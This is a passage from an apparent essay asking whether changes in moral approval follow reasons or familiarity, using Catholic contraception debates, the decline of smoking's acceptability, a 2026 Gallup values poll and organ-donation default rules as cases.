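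These letters bore directly on the Church's argument, because if sex is meant to unite husband and wife, it matters whether the permitted method drives them apart. Some couples also used the appeal to nature against rhythm, pointing out that a woman's desire is strongest at ovulation, when rhythm requires her to abstain. Six couples who wrote jointly wanted moral discussion to start from the purposes of marriage rather than from each sexual act in isolation, much as the commission's majority did.

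The couples look like good examples of people following reasons, since they were committed Catholics who had tried the approved method. In the final survey, the wives were 31 on average and the couples had almost five children. But the replies were more mixed than Crowley suggested. Fehring and McGraw (2002) re-examined the survey in *Spiritual Responses to the Regulation of Birth*. The Crowleys had distributed it through local leaders, not to a random sample. Of the 158 couples who replied, 74% said rhythm had harmed their marriage in some way, but 64% said it had helped in some way. Crowley told the commission that nobody thought rhythm fostered married love, yet 18% said it had contributed to harmony between husband and wife. The movement had also invited speakers from Planned Parenthood and printed articles calling for change, so its members' views did not come from experience alone.

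Fehring and McGraw put similar questions to 191 couples using a newer natural method, said to be more reliable and to require less abstinence. Over 80% said it had helped their marriage, and only about 5% said it had harmed it. We would expect this if couples were judging by results. However, all the couples belonged to an association for users of the method, and people who had hated it would probably have left.

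Experience with the rhythm method can't easily explain why young Catholics rejected the ban on contraception. The historian Leslie Tentler notes in Commonweal that 78% of Catholic wives aged 20 to 24 were using forbidden methods in 1970, a higher share than among Catholic wives in general. Few of them can have spent long struggling with rhythm, though they might have learned from their mothers' struggles or heard about the leaked reports. But many Catholics today do not seem to know the argument they are rejecting. In a 2018 poll for Conscience, again a campaigning source, only 14% knew that *Humanae Vitae* was about birth control.

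### Did practice change first and belief follow?

More than half of Catholic wives were using forbidden methods before the commission finished its report and someone leaked it. Perhaps many couples started using contraception first and found a justification later.

The best evidence of how Catholics judged their own use of contraception comes from Ireland, where both the law and the Church restricted it. *The Catholic Church, ‘Sympathetic’ Priests and Religious Influences on Family Planning Practices* (Kelly, 2023) draws on interviews, magazines and letters to the Archbishop of Dublin. Some interviewees had used contraception while believing, or half believing, that it was wrong. One woman soon gave up the pill because she "tortured" herself about it. A worker at a Limerick clinic remembered many women asking to have their contraceptive coils taken out for the pope's visit in 1979.

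Others looked for a priest who would give them permission. One Dublin woman on the pill travelled 320 miles round trip every month to confess to a priest in Cork. James Good, a Cork priest, had rejected the encyclical on the day it came out, and his bishop had then barred him from hearing confessions. A doctor advised another woman to avoid "an old lad" and confess to a young priest. Many women did not mention contraception in confession. Someone who chooses a confessor for the answer he will give is not really asking whether contraception is wrong, though she may already have decided that for good reasons and want only the Church's forgiveness.

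Priests sometimes changed their minds because of what they heard in confession. Bernárd Lynch, newly ordained, listened to women at the shrine of Knock who had six or eight children and could not feed another. At first he just gave them absolution, but his conscience began to trouble him, and he started telling them to follow their own consciences.

Even if practice changed first, familiarity with using contraception can't explain why people started using it. The 30% of wives who were using it in 1955 had grown up with the ban. They presumably had reasons, such as money, health or exhaustion, and the commission's majority thought such reasons were morally relevant. For some women the argument clearly came first. A 28-year-old Irish mother of four could see no moral difference between the safe period and the pill, so she went on the pill.

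Using contraception did not reliably make people comfortable with it, either. Kelly found that guilt could last throughout a couple's fertile years. Familiarity also fails to explain the age pattern in the United States today. According to Evans and Corichi, 13% of all Americans under 30 consider contraceptives morally wrong, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over, although the pill has been available for the younger group's entire lives.

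### Did the Church lose its authority for other reasons?

Shaw blames the upheaval of the late 1960s, which brought campus revolts and a sexual revolution. Many Catholics had concluded from the Second Vatican Council, the 1962–65 assembly of bishops that reformed the Church, that other old rules would go too. Wealthy foundations were also promoting population control. Shaw also blames Paul VI's long delay, which gave supporters of change time to organize and encouraged people to think the ban would soon end. Gallup's 1965 poll supports him on this last point. People who expect a rule to disappear may stop feeling bound by it without deciding whether the act is wrong.

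Tentler thinks the encyclical itself did much to weaken the Church's authority. It forced couples who were disobeying the ban on contraception, or close to it, to think hard about that authority, and most quickly concluded that their own conscience came first on this matter. Confession had begun to decline before 1968, but she believes contraception had a great deal to do with that too. If she is right, the loss of authority was largely a result of the dispute over contraception, so it can't be the dispute's whole cause.

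A general collapse of the Church's authority should also have weakened its other prohibitions. Yet 55% of the Catholics surveyed by Evans and Corichi said abortion is morally wrong and 56% said the same of pornography, compared with the 13% who condemned contraceptives. Catholics may have found the case against contraception unusually weak. They may also have come to think like their neighbours, since the figures for all Americans are similar: 47% for abortion, 52% for pornography and 8% for contraceptives.

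This explanation fits weekly churchgoers less well. They have not turned away from the Church, but nearly three-quarters of them want it to allow birth control. This particular teaching must have failed to convince them, most likely because of married couples' experience, at least for the generation that had tried the rhythm method. That generation's children and grandchildren could have picked up the same view from the people around them without thinking much about it.

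### The sense of the faithful

Catholics also disagree about what the change in opinion proves. Church tradition includes the idea of a "sense of the faithful", through which the Holy Spirit guides ordinary believers towards the truth. Fuchs and colleagues appealed to this idea in 1966, writing that believers sensed that a teaching which condemned couples to long and often heroic abstinence could not be founded on the truth.

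Shaw replied in Catholic World Report that an overwhelming majority of American Catholics had agreed with the ban as late as 1963. He argues that if majority opinion shows what is true, then either contraception was wrong before the encyclical and acceptable after it, or the Holy Spirit changed his mind. He finds both absurd, and thinks a campaign by foundations, Planned Parenthood and parts of the media better explains the shift. When Gallup recorded a fall in approval of birth control in 2026, the Catholic ethicist Joseph Meaney made a similar point, that "what is right is not necessarily popular" (Catholic World Report, *Gallup poll*, 2026).

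Shaw is right that the number of people who hold a view doesn't prove it correct. But he overlooks the possibility that the earlier majority was mistaken, or had never really judged the matter for itself. One of the women Kelly interviewed said she had avoided artificial methods because "that's the way we were drummed into us". If campaigning casts doubt on the later consensus, sermons and the threat of losing absolution cast doubt on the earlier one. The minority theologians also appealed to a consensus, stressing that faithful Christians had always rejected contraception.

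The appeal to the faithful is stronger if it rests on what they know from experience, because such testimony could count even if most Catholics disagreed with it. Crowley reminded the commission that the Church had listened to business people when it reconsidered its teaching on usury, and suggested that married couples might deserve a similar hearing. They knew first-hand how the rhythm method affected a marriage, which celibate theologians could not.

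Experience alone could not settle the question, because people with similar experiences reached opposite conclusions. A woman from Longford with fourteen children, whose doctors had warned her that another pregnancy would be fatal, wrote to the Archbishop of Dublin in 1971 to congratulate him on condemning contraception. Paul VI knew that many people found the rule very hard to keep, but he answered that nobody may do evil for the sake of a good result. To show that contraception is not an evil, his critics also had to argue that morality applies to a marriage as a whole and not to each act within it. Couples could testify to the harm that abstinence had done them, but their testimony could not establish this claim.

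## Smoking and other familiar practices that lost approval

IVF and contraception both gained approval while they were becoming common, so it is hard to tell how much familiarity contributed. A better test is a practice that lost approval after it had become familiar. Cigarette smoke was one of the most familiar parts of American life in the 1950s. According to Gallup's *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, 41% of adults smoked in 1944 and 45% in 1954. The rest breathed other people's smoke in restaurants, at work and on aeroplanes. If familiarity alone produced approval, people should have continued to approve of smoking.

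### How cigarettes became acceptable

Many Americans had already condemned cigarettes when they were new. *The Cigarette, Risk, and American Culture* (Brandt, 1990) describes a powerful movement against them in the early twentieth century. By the First World War, about thirteen states had banned or regulated their sale, and the car maker Henry Ford was warning that almost every criminal was a habitual smoker. The reformers mixed moral and medical objections, and their medical evidence was weak.

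Smoking spread despite early campaigns against it. Americans smoked 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 and 4,318 in 1965. Tate (2016) points out in *Anti-Smoking Movement from 1950* that the early campaigners faced a product that was only getting established, while their successors faced one that was widely accepted.

Evidence that smoking was safe can't explain that acceptance, because research was finding the opposite. Researchers associated heavy smoking with cancer in 1928, and in 1938 the statistician Raymond Pearl found that smokers had shorter life expectancies. Most people probably never heard of either finding. Advertising, addiction and habituation are more plausible explanations.

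### What the health evidence changed

In January 1964 US Surgeon General Luther Terry announced that a committee had reviewed some 7,000 publications and found that the death rate from lung cancer was 1,000% higher among men who smoked than among nonsmokers. Smoking among US adults fell from 42% that year to 26% in 1989. By then half of all living Americans who had ever smoked had quit, so the decline was not only due to younger generations replacing older ones. The Associated Press's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1 in 11, and attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans and education campaigns as well as falling social acceptability.

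But quitting a habit is different from condemning it. Someone may believe that smoking kills smokers and still think they are entitled to take the risk. Brandt writes that by the late 1970s the campaign against smoking had stalled over the idea that people may do as they please with their own bodies.

Studies of second-hand smoke indicated that people who breathe others' smoke have a higher risk of lung cancer, and a 1986 Surgeon General's report supported this finding. The number of local communities restricting smoking in public places rose from 90 in 1985 to 320 by mid-1988, and in early 1990 smoking ended on virtually all domestic flights. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency put second-hand smoke in its top class of carcinogens, which, according to *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions*, prompted several states to debate workplace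 bans.

Public opinion on smoking is harder to follow than these events. Gallup's yearly list of 20 moral questions does not include smoking, so most of the evidence is about what people wanted the law to do. The figures below come from *Half of Americans Say Second-Hand Smoke Is "Very Harmful"* (Carlson, 2001), *Increased Support for Smoking Bans in Public Places* (Moore, 2005), and Gallup's *Support for Complete Smoking Ban Increases*, which covers 2013.

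| Year | Second-hand smoke is "very harmful" | Ban smoking in restaurants | Make smoking illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | not asked | 17% | no figure |
| 1990 | not asked | 30% | 14% |
| 1994 | 36% | 38% | 11% |
| 1999 | 43% | 40% | no figure |
| 2001 | 52% | 44% | 14% |
| 2005 | no figure | 54% | 16% |
| 2013 | 59% | no figure | 22% |

Between 1987 and 2005, support for banning smoking in restaurants tripled, while support for outlawing cigarettes hardly changed. The argument from harm to others would lead people to draw this distinction, because it counts against smoking next to somebody but not against smoking alone. Habituation would not, since people had been as used to smoke in restaurants as anywhere else. Later figures fit the harm argument less well. Route Fifty's *Poll Finds One-Quarter of Americans Believe Smoking Should be Banned* (2018) reports that by then a quarter of Americans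 wanted to outlaw smoking altogether.

### Opinion that ran ahead of the evidence, and behind it

Many people had turned against smoking in public before the studies of the 1980s. The polling company Roper found 51% in favour of a ban on smoking in public in 1976, according to the Marist Poll. Support fell to 41% in 1982, so opposition to smoking did not rise steadily as research accumulated.

Some evidence about the effects of smoke on nonsmokers existed in the 1970s, but it was thin. The Public Health Service (1975) made these effects one of the four subjects of its annual review. Bayer and Colgrove (2002), in *Science, politics, and ideology in the campaign against environmental tobacco smoke*, conclude that activists of that decade relied on "suggestive and incomplete evidence" to demand far-reaching bans. They add that campaigners worried about bystanders but also wanted bans to make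 cigarettes less socially acceptable, since Americans resent being told what is good for them. A recollection published with Jacobson's *The Evolution of the Female Cigarette* (1983) supports this. Jesse Steinfeld, who was Surgeon General in 1971, thought at the time that peer pressure and laws protecting nonsmokers would reduce smoking more than further health warnings would.

However, nonsmokers knew without epidemiological evidence that smoke stings the eyes. Discomfort is also a harm, though a minor one, and it may be all that many people had in mind in 1976. It may also explain why 55% of smokers in a 1983 Gallup survey, and 64% in 1987, said that smokers should refrain from smoking in front of nonsmokers. That opinion is closer to a moral judgment than an opinion about the law is, although some smokers may have meant only that it was bad manners.

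After 2001, support for smoking bans grew more than the belief that second-hand smoke was very harmful. Hot Air's *Endgame* (2011) reports that support for banning smoking in all public places was 39% in 2001, stayed about the same until 2007, and reached a majority in 2011. By 2013 it was 55%, up 16 points since 2001, while the share who thought second-hand smoke very harmful had risen by only 7 points. Moore had noticed something similar in 2005. Most Americans had thought second-hand smoke harmful since the mid-1990s, and he suggested that public culture was now moving in the same direction as the new state and local laws.

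Moore's explanation sounds like status quo bias or conformity, but people in places with bans had also learned that restaurants stayed open and the air was cleaner. A later section describes a study of an Ontario smoking ban that separates these possibilities better than polls can.

Medical evidence alone was not enough to make people condemn smoking. Danes could read the same research as Americans, but *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?*, which compares smokers in the two countries, classes Denmark as lenient towards smoking.

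### Moralization and disgust

The psychologist Paul Rozin used smoking as his main example of what he called moralization. *The Process of Moralization* (Rozin, 1999) defines it as the process that turns preferences into values, either in one person's life or across a culture. Once people see an activity as a moral matter, governments and institutions take more interest in it, individuals feel entitled to reproach those who do it, and parents pass the attitude on to their children more reliably. People also look for further reasons to support their view, and sometimes come to find the activity disgusting. Rozin thought moralization was more likely in mainly Protestant cultures, and when the activity harms children or people associate it with a stigmatized group.

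In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) described moralization as something that happens to morally neutral activities. This does not quite fit the cigarette, which was a moral issue before 1920, lost that status and then regained it. Rozin and his colleagues also recognized the reverse process, which they called amoralization, and gave divorce and marijuana as examples.

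For their own study, they collected questionnaires in 1987 from 103 people around the University of Pennsylvania who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it. They compared 36 who had started for moral or ecological reasons with 26 who had started for their health. The moral group found meat more disgusting, averaging 9.9 against the health group's 6.9 on a combined measure of disgust, nausea and contamination. This group also agreed with more reasons for avoiding meat, including reasons unrelated to morality or health. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they disliked the taste, smell, texture and look of meat.

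In a 1999 study, Rozin and Leher Singh found that moral judgment of cigarette smoking is also linked to disgust. The link could mean that disgust leads people to condemn smoking, or that people who condemn smoking come to find it disgusting. The research on vegetarians suggests the second. Rozin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 12% of vegetarians said they gave up meat partly because of dislike or repulsion, though many felt nauseated by it later. If smoking followed the same course, disgust came after the condemnation and probably helped it last. The vegetarians' long lists of reasons also suggest that people who give many reasons for condemning smoking may have acquired most of them after making up their minds.

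Experiments can separate harm from disgust more cleanly. Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 2,055 people for *Health Behaviors are Moralized when Perceived to Cause Harm*. In one, described in Psychology in Action's *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*, participants read about someone who went to a public event while ill. The studies' descriptions varied whether the illness was contagious and whether it had visible symptoms. People judged the behaviour most harshly when the illness was contagious, and unpleasant symptoms alone did not have the same effect.

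In the other experiment, participants read either that sleep aids such as melatonin cause traffic deaths by making drivers drowsy, or that they prevent deaths by helping drivers sleep. The first group came to see taking sleep aids as wrong, and the second came to see it as praiseworthy. This is close to a demonstration that moral judgments follow reasons, because the participants' judgments depended on which evidence they read. But they had little at stake, whereas smokers and their families in 1986 had a great deal.

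Psychologists still disagree about how general the result is. *Attitude Moralization*, a review of two experiments and a field study, argues that moral conviction probably does not come from perceived harm. The case that disgust drives moral conviction has also weakened. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* describes a meta-analysis of experiments that made people feel disgust for reasons unrelated to the act they were judging. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect on moral judgment was not significantly different from zero.

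### The falling status of smokers

People may also have condemned smoking because they looked down on smokers. Brandt describes how the public image of the smoker changed from the independent Marlboro man to someone weak, irrational and addicted. Smokers' social position also changed, as the smoking rate fell from 28% to 18% among college graduates between 1974 and 1985 but only from 36% to 34% among everyone else.

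Some evidence from vaping suggests that people condemn a practice more when they dislike those who take part in it. Arhiri, Gherman and Holman (2022), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moralization*, surveyed 348 Romanians who did not vape, shortly before a parliamentary vote on restricting it. Those with a lower opinion of vapers moralized vaping more, even after the researchers allowed for disgust, moral views about smoking and beliefs about harm to children. But the other factors in the analysis, including these, explained about 56% of the differences between people, and opinions of vapers added only about 2 percentage points. The survey also can't show whether people condemned vaping because they disliked vapers or disliked vapers because they condemned vaping.

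The effects of status and evidence on attitudes to smoking are hard to separate. College graduates probably quit faster because they took the health warnings more seriously or found them easier to act on. If so, the evidence helped turn smoking into a habit of people with less education, which may have made it easier to condemn. People who condemned smoking for that reason would not be responding to the evidence, even though it helped cause their judgment, because a smoker's lack of a degree has no bearing on whether the smoke harms anyone.

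Evidence of harm to others best explains which kinds of smoking Americans turned against, but it doesn't explain well when they did so or how far they went. Irritation with smoking and campaigns against it came before much of the evidence, and the bans, along with contempt for smokers, probably turned opinion further against smoking than the evidence did.

### Gallup's values poll of May 2026

Smoking lost approval over decades. In a May 2026 survey, Gallup found that acceptance of five behaviours had dropped significantly in a single year, and that acceptance of several others, including medical testing on animals, was at a record low.

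| Behaviour | An earlier figure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 92% (2022) | 90% | 83% |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 70% (2022) | 67% | 58% |
| Gambling | 71% (2022) | 63% | 57% |
| Sex between teenagers | 46% (2022) | 41% | 35% |
| Cloning animals | 40% (2018) | 34% | 27% |
| Death penalty | 71% (2006) | 56% | 52% |
| Medical testing on animals | no figure | 47% | 45% |

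The 2025 figures are from Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues*, except the cloning figure, which is from Gallup's own series. Most of the earlier figures are from Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) and Faith Talk 590's *Moral Acceptance of Birth Control, Gambling Drops Sharply in New Gallup Poll* (2026). The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) gives the 2006 figure for executions.

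Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults and reports a margin of error of 4 percentage points. That margin applies to shares near one half, and for a share of 83% it is about 3 points. The margin for a change between two polls is larger because both polls have errors. If the 2025 poll was equally precise, acceptance of birth control fell by 7 points, give or take about 4. Acceptance of gambling fell by 6 points with a margin of about 5.5, which is barely significant. The 2-point drop for animal testing is too small to be meaningful by itself, but *Morality Views in the U.S* (Stephen's Lighthouse, 2026) reports that acceptance of animal testing, like acceptance of the death penalty, has generally drifted downward over the whole series.

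With 20 questions, chance alone should produce about one significant change a year. Five changes in the same direction are too many to explain that way, but they are not independent, because the same 1,001 people answered every question. If Gallup happened to reach an unusually strict group, many of the figures would have dropped together. Acceptance of gambling had already fallen 8 points between 2022 and 2025, so its decline is probably real. Acceptance of birth control had fallen only 2 points, and the larger fall that followed appears in only one poll.

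Nobody has established why acceptance fell. In *Americans' morals hit a puritanical streak* (2026), Megan Brenan, a senior editor at Gallup, told Axios that independents accounted for much of the shift. Their acceptance of birth control fell by 11 points and of gambling by 13. She thought the change might be a pendulum swinging back or "a real beginning of something". Axios links it to the Republican resurgence and growing religiosity among young men. The Catholic bishop James Conley, whom Zeale quotes in *Gallup* (2026), sees a trend towards sounder moral reasoning, especially among the young.

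A darker public mood could also explain the loss of approval for birth control. The share of Americans who rated the country's moral values as poor rose from 44% to 56% in a year, and the share who thought those values were getting worse rose from 66% to 80%. But in 2024, 81% thought they were getting worse and 90% still accepted birth control, so such pessimism does not usually go with disapproval of birth control.

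If acceptance of birth control really fell, neither simple theory easily explains it. Americans did not suddenly have less contact with contraception between 2025 and 2026, so habituation does not explain a fall. There was also no obvious new evidence that contraception is harmful. Conley may be right that some people heard an argument and found it convincing, but Gallup did not ask for reasons. Cohort replacement is far too slow to explain a one-year fall, but conformity could produce a quick change, particularly among people without firm views who sensed that the political climate had shifted.

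Gambling differs because people may well have had new information. Axios notes that prediction markets, where people bet on news, sports and politics, have become popular and controversial. Americans probably saw more gambling than before and approved of it less. Familiarity can lower approval by bringing people into more contact with a practice's victims.

Hardly anyone has met a cloned animal, so people's familiarity with animal cloning is of a weaker kind. Gallup found that 31% considered it acceptable in 2001, and in most years since, the figure has stayed between 29% and 38%. Acceptance of human cloning rose from 7% in 2001 to 16% in 2018, then fell to 9%. The films and jokes that worried Kass seem to have done very little to increase acceptance of human cloning.

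### What familiarity can still explain

Smoking shows that a familiar practice can lose approval it has held for decades, but it does not show that habituation has no effect. Getting used to smoke may have helped cigarettes gain acceptance between the wars, while the scientific evidence was turning against them. It may also have delayed the later condemnation by making smoke something people hardly noticed.

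Habituation could even have contributed to the decline once it had begun. As smokers quit and bans spread, people spent less time around smoke and may have lost their tolerance for it. Rozin and colleagues remarked in 1997 that people seemed more annoyed than before by smoke in their eyes. Lost tolerance can't have started the decline, because smoke was still common when half the public first wanted it banned. In 1974, two years before that poll, 41% of Americans had bought cigarettes in the previous week. But if lost tolerance mattered later, people who had moved to smoke-free workplaces should have objected more strongly to smoking than colleagues who still worked among smokers, even if both groups believed it was equally dangerous.

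## Organ donation, default rules and what consent shows

Large majorities of Americans and Britons approve of organ donation, but the number of people who formally consent depends heavily on the law. Under an opt-in rule, people are donors only if they register, while under an opt-out rule, also known as presumed consent, they are donors unless they object. Both are default rules, which determine what happens to people who make no choice. If a government can multiply the number of consenting citizens by changing the default, their consent is doubtful evidence that they accept donation, and even more doubtful evidence of their reasons.

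### Approval, willingness and registration

Before the first human heart transplant in December 1967, Knutson asked 305 graduate students of public health about the ethics of using parts of dead bodies (*Body transplants and ethical values*, 1968). Most held views that matched medical practice at the time, and they tended to be cautious about changing it. Public health students are a poor guide to the general public, but their answers suggest that transplantation did not outrage everyone when it was new.

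*Surgery*, a Time article from the early days of heart transplants, presented the real moral difficulty as medical uncertainty about whether a donor was dead. Doctors and even lifeguards often revive people whose heart and breathing have stopped, so it was unclear how a surgeon could be sure. Someone could have this worry without thinking it wrong to take organs from the dead.

American opinion on organ donation has barely changed since regular national surveys began. The US Health Resources and Services Administration's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025) questioned 10,008 adults between September 2024 and February 2025 and found that 93% supported donation. Support has stayed between 90% and 95% in all five surveys since 1993, so whatever led Americans to accept donation had mostly taken effect by then.

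Willingness to donate is lower than approval and seems equally stable. In a 1991 Gallup poll, 73% said they would probably want their own organs donated. In the 2025 survey, 54% had signed up as donors and 47% of the rest wanted their organs donated, for a total of about 75%.

Registration, by contrast, has grown a great deal since the early 1990s, when only 28% of Americans had signed a donor card. Approval and willingness hardly changed, so the growth probably has more to do with how often and how conveniently people are asked. Nine in ten registered donors signed up through a motor vehicle office.

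Some people who approve of donation in general also have reservations about particular body parts. Only 64% of Americans would donate their hands and 46% their face, almost the same as in 2019. In Britain, according to *Presumed Dissent?*, an article on opt-out laws, 15% of registered donors exclude at least one organ or tissue, most often the corneas.

Approval of organ donation can change substantially. In Denmark, public support was very low in the 1990s, when the country became the last in Europe to recognize brain death, but by 2016 it was among the highest in Europe (Nordfalk, Olejaz and colleagues, 2016, *From motivation to acceptability*). Denmark had an opt-in rule, and only about 4% of Danes had registered in a comparison published in 2003, so being donors by default can't be why Danes came to approve of donation.

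### The 2003 experiment

That comparison comes from a study by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, which persuaded many governments that defaults matter. They asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were not donors unless they opted in. A second group imagined a state where people were donors unless they opted out. The third group had no default and had to choose. Changing one's status took a single mouse click.

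*In the Literature* (2005), a commentary in an American medical ethics journal, reports that 42% of people agreed to be donors under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% when they had to choose. It calls this troubling because the form of the question seemed to matter more than people's actual preferences.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared 11 European countries. On average, about 15% of people had consented in the four opt-in countries, against 98% in the seven opt-out countries. The rate was 12% in Germany, which was opt-in, and 99.98% in neighbouring Austria, which was opt-out. Persuasion seemed to have less effect than the default. In 1998 the Netherlands, then an opt-in country, sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but the consent rate did not change.

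But the German percentage is the share of people who signed up, while the Austrian one is the share who did not object, so an Austrian who had never heard of the rule counted the same as an enthusiastic donor. Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?* that eminent researchers have overlooked this difference. He quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, who presented the chart as showing how many people in each country are willing to donate.

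### Which default misstates what people want?

The forced-choice group seems to show that opt-in misrepresents far more people than opt-out does. If its 79% is the true share of willing donors, an opt-in rule that records 42% misses 37 willing people in every 100, while an opt-out rule that records 82% wrongly includes only 3.

But the choices were hypothetical, and the groups were small, with 54 people in the opt-in group and 46 in the forced-choice group. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, ran a similar experiment connected to the Massachusetts donor registry, so the 1,043 participants could change their actual donor status. Some saw a box they could tick to opt in, and others had to answer yes or no. Among the 377 who were not yet donors, the yes/no question produced slightly fewer registrations than the tick box, though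 the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of those 377 had presumably declined to register before, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Kessler and Roth therefore also looked at everyone who was asked at motor vehicle offices in three states. California switched to a yes/no question in 2011 and New York in 2013, while Hawaii switched away from one in 2014. The combined effect was close to zero. They did not test an opt-out rule, because American law requires donors to say yes.

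If a real yes/no question registers no more donors than opt-in, the 79% probably overstates how many people will commit themselves. In the 2025 survey, about 75% of Americans wanted their organs donated and 54% had registered, so the present opt-in rule misses about 21 willing people in every 100. If Americans opted out as rarely as Europeans in the 2003 comparison, an opt-out rule would record about 98% as donors and wrongly include about 23 in every 100, an error of similar size in the opposite direction.

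The errors are not morally equivalent. If the law treats a willing donor as unwilling, patients may die waiting for an organ. If it wrongly treats someone as willing, surgeons may use that person's body against their wishes. Johnson and Goldstein acknowledged this tradeoff, and counting errors cannot resolve it.

People may also have no settled preference for a default to misstate. In a later article, *Defaults and donation decisions*, Johnson and Goldstein argue that people construct their decision about donation in response to the question. When Virginia asked drivers to decide, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. A default assigns people like them an answer they have not reached themselves.

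### Why a default changes answers

There are four main explanations, and they have different implications for whether people are following reasons.

One explanation is effort, since registering or opting out can mean finding a form and posting it. This may explain some of the gap between countries, but it can't explain much of the result of an experiment in which people could change their status with one click. People may still want to avoid thinking about their own death. But if that were the main obstacle to registering, forcing people to answer should have raised registrations in Massachusetts, and it didn't.

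People may also take the default as a recommendation. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein tested this in 2006. When they asked participants to choose a default as if they were making policy, those who favoured donation were more likely to choose opt-out. They told other participants which default policymakers had chosen, and these participants were more likely to infer that the policymakers thought people ought to be donors if the default was opt-out. Following such a recommendation can be sensible when officials know more about the need for organs or the safety of the system, but officials have no special knowledge of how much someone cares about being buried whole.

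Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, could make defaults affect choices even if people don't take them as recommendations. Someone who is a donor by default may see opting out as taking a chance of life away from a patient, while someone who isn't may see opting in as giving up part of their body. They compare the same two outcomes from different starting points, and neither has learned anything about donation from the default.

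Finally, the default may change what donating means. In 2012 the psychologists Shai Davidai, Thomas Gilovich and Lee Ross asked Americans to compare organ donation with other generous acts. When participants believed the donor lived in an opt-in country, they placed donation close to leaving half one's wealth to charity. When the country was opt-out, they placed it between letting someone go ahead in a queue and volunteering some time to help the poor. They also thought worse of people who refused under an opt-out rule. The default therefore affects moral judgments about how admirable donating is and how blameworthy refusing is, but people could agree on both and still disagree about whether donation is permissible.

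Information may also affect registration. In one part of their experiment, Kessler and Roth showed some participants a list of the organs a donor can give. The list raised registration among non-donors by about 12 percentage points, though the result was only borderline statistically significant. Participants who saw the list also tended to give higher estimates of how many lives one donor could save, so some of them may have registered because they had learned a reason to.

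### What happened when countries changed the rule

An opt-out law can increase recorded consent immediately, but patients benefit only if donations also rise. Even in Johnson and Goldstein's analysis, opt-out countries had about 16% more deceased donors than opt-in countries after adjustment for other differences, a much smaller gap than the one in consent.

In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) compared six countries that switched to an opt-out rule with 18 that kept an opt-in rule from 2000 to 2023. The table gives their estimates of how the switch changed the annual number of donors per million people.

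| Country | Date of switch | Deceased donors per million | Living donors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.7 (not significant) | −3.8 (not significant) |
| Argentina | December 2005 | +5.2 | −4.9 (not significant) |
| Wales | December 2015 | +4.9 | −3.6 (not significant) |
| England | May 2020 | −3.3 | −7.4 |
| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.6 (not significant) | −2.2 |
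| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.6 (not significant) | −5.6 |
| Average | | +1.2 (not significant) | −4.6 |

The number of deceased donors rose in Wales, fell in England, and showed no clear change in the Netherlands. England switched to an opt-out system during the first wave of Covid-19, which disrupted transplant programmes. The comparison countries had the pandemic too, but it may have affected England's hospitals more, so the fall in England may have little to do with the law.

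*Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) instead compared Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales with their own earlier trends. Donation was already rising by nearly 3% a year, and the switch to opt-out neither raised it further nor made it rise faster. The best estimate was a fall of about 2% in the odds of donation, with a small rise also possible. The choice of comparison probably explains part of the disagreement with Güntürkün and colleagues over countries such as Wales. Wales could have done no better than its own trend predicted while doing better than countries that kept opt-in.

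Dallacker and colleagues could use only five of the 39 opt-out countries they identified, mainly because many others had switched before good records began. Earlier research was more favourable to opt-out. In their review *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) concluded that donation and transplant rates are higher under opt-out, although they considered it only one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues object that earlier studies of countries that switched did not account for donation rates that were already rising before the switch. Spain, which has the world's highest donation rate, adopted an opt-out law in 1979, but donations began to rise only ten years later. Observers attribute that rise to changes such as a national network of transplant coordinators.

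The fall in living donors may be the more important finding. *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates* (Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson, 2014) also found fewer living donors in opt-out countries. Güntürkün and colleagues surveyed 435 Germans and Austrians and found that Austrians were less willing than Germans to give an organ to a friend or stranger while alive, but equally willing to give one to a close relative. They think people under an opt-out rule assume that the dead now supply enough organs. If so, people are responding to a false belief about consequences.

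### Families who refuse

Opt-out laws may increase organ donation less than hoped because families can often block it. In Chile, Sweden and Wales, doctors need the agreement of the next of kin even if the dead person never opted out. Dallacker and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that switching to an opt-out default alone would increase organ recovery by no more than 5% where families have this power.

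Relatives have to guess what the dead person wanted. In the 2025 American survey, 85% said they would donate a family member's organs if that person had told them they wanted to be a donor, and 69% said they would if they did not know the person's wishes. Dallacker and colleagues suggest that an opt-out rule can make guessing harder, because relatives treat a presumed wish as weaker evidence than an explicit one.

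Kessler and Roth found something similar under opt-in. They asked 803 people online whether relatives should donate a dead person's organs. If the person had registered, 94% said yes. The figure was 38% if the person had left an opt-in box blank, and 27% if the person had answered "no" to a yes/no question. People evidently treated a blank box as closer to a refusal than to consent, but not as a clear refusal.

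### Endorsement, acquiescence or silence

People remain on the list under an opt-out rule for different reasons. Some know the rule and want to donate, which is endorsement. Others know the rule and acquiesce, staying on the list despite having doubts or no strong view. Still others have never considered the question or don't know that the law has made them donors, so we can't infer from their silence what they accept.

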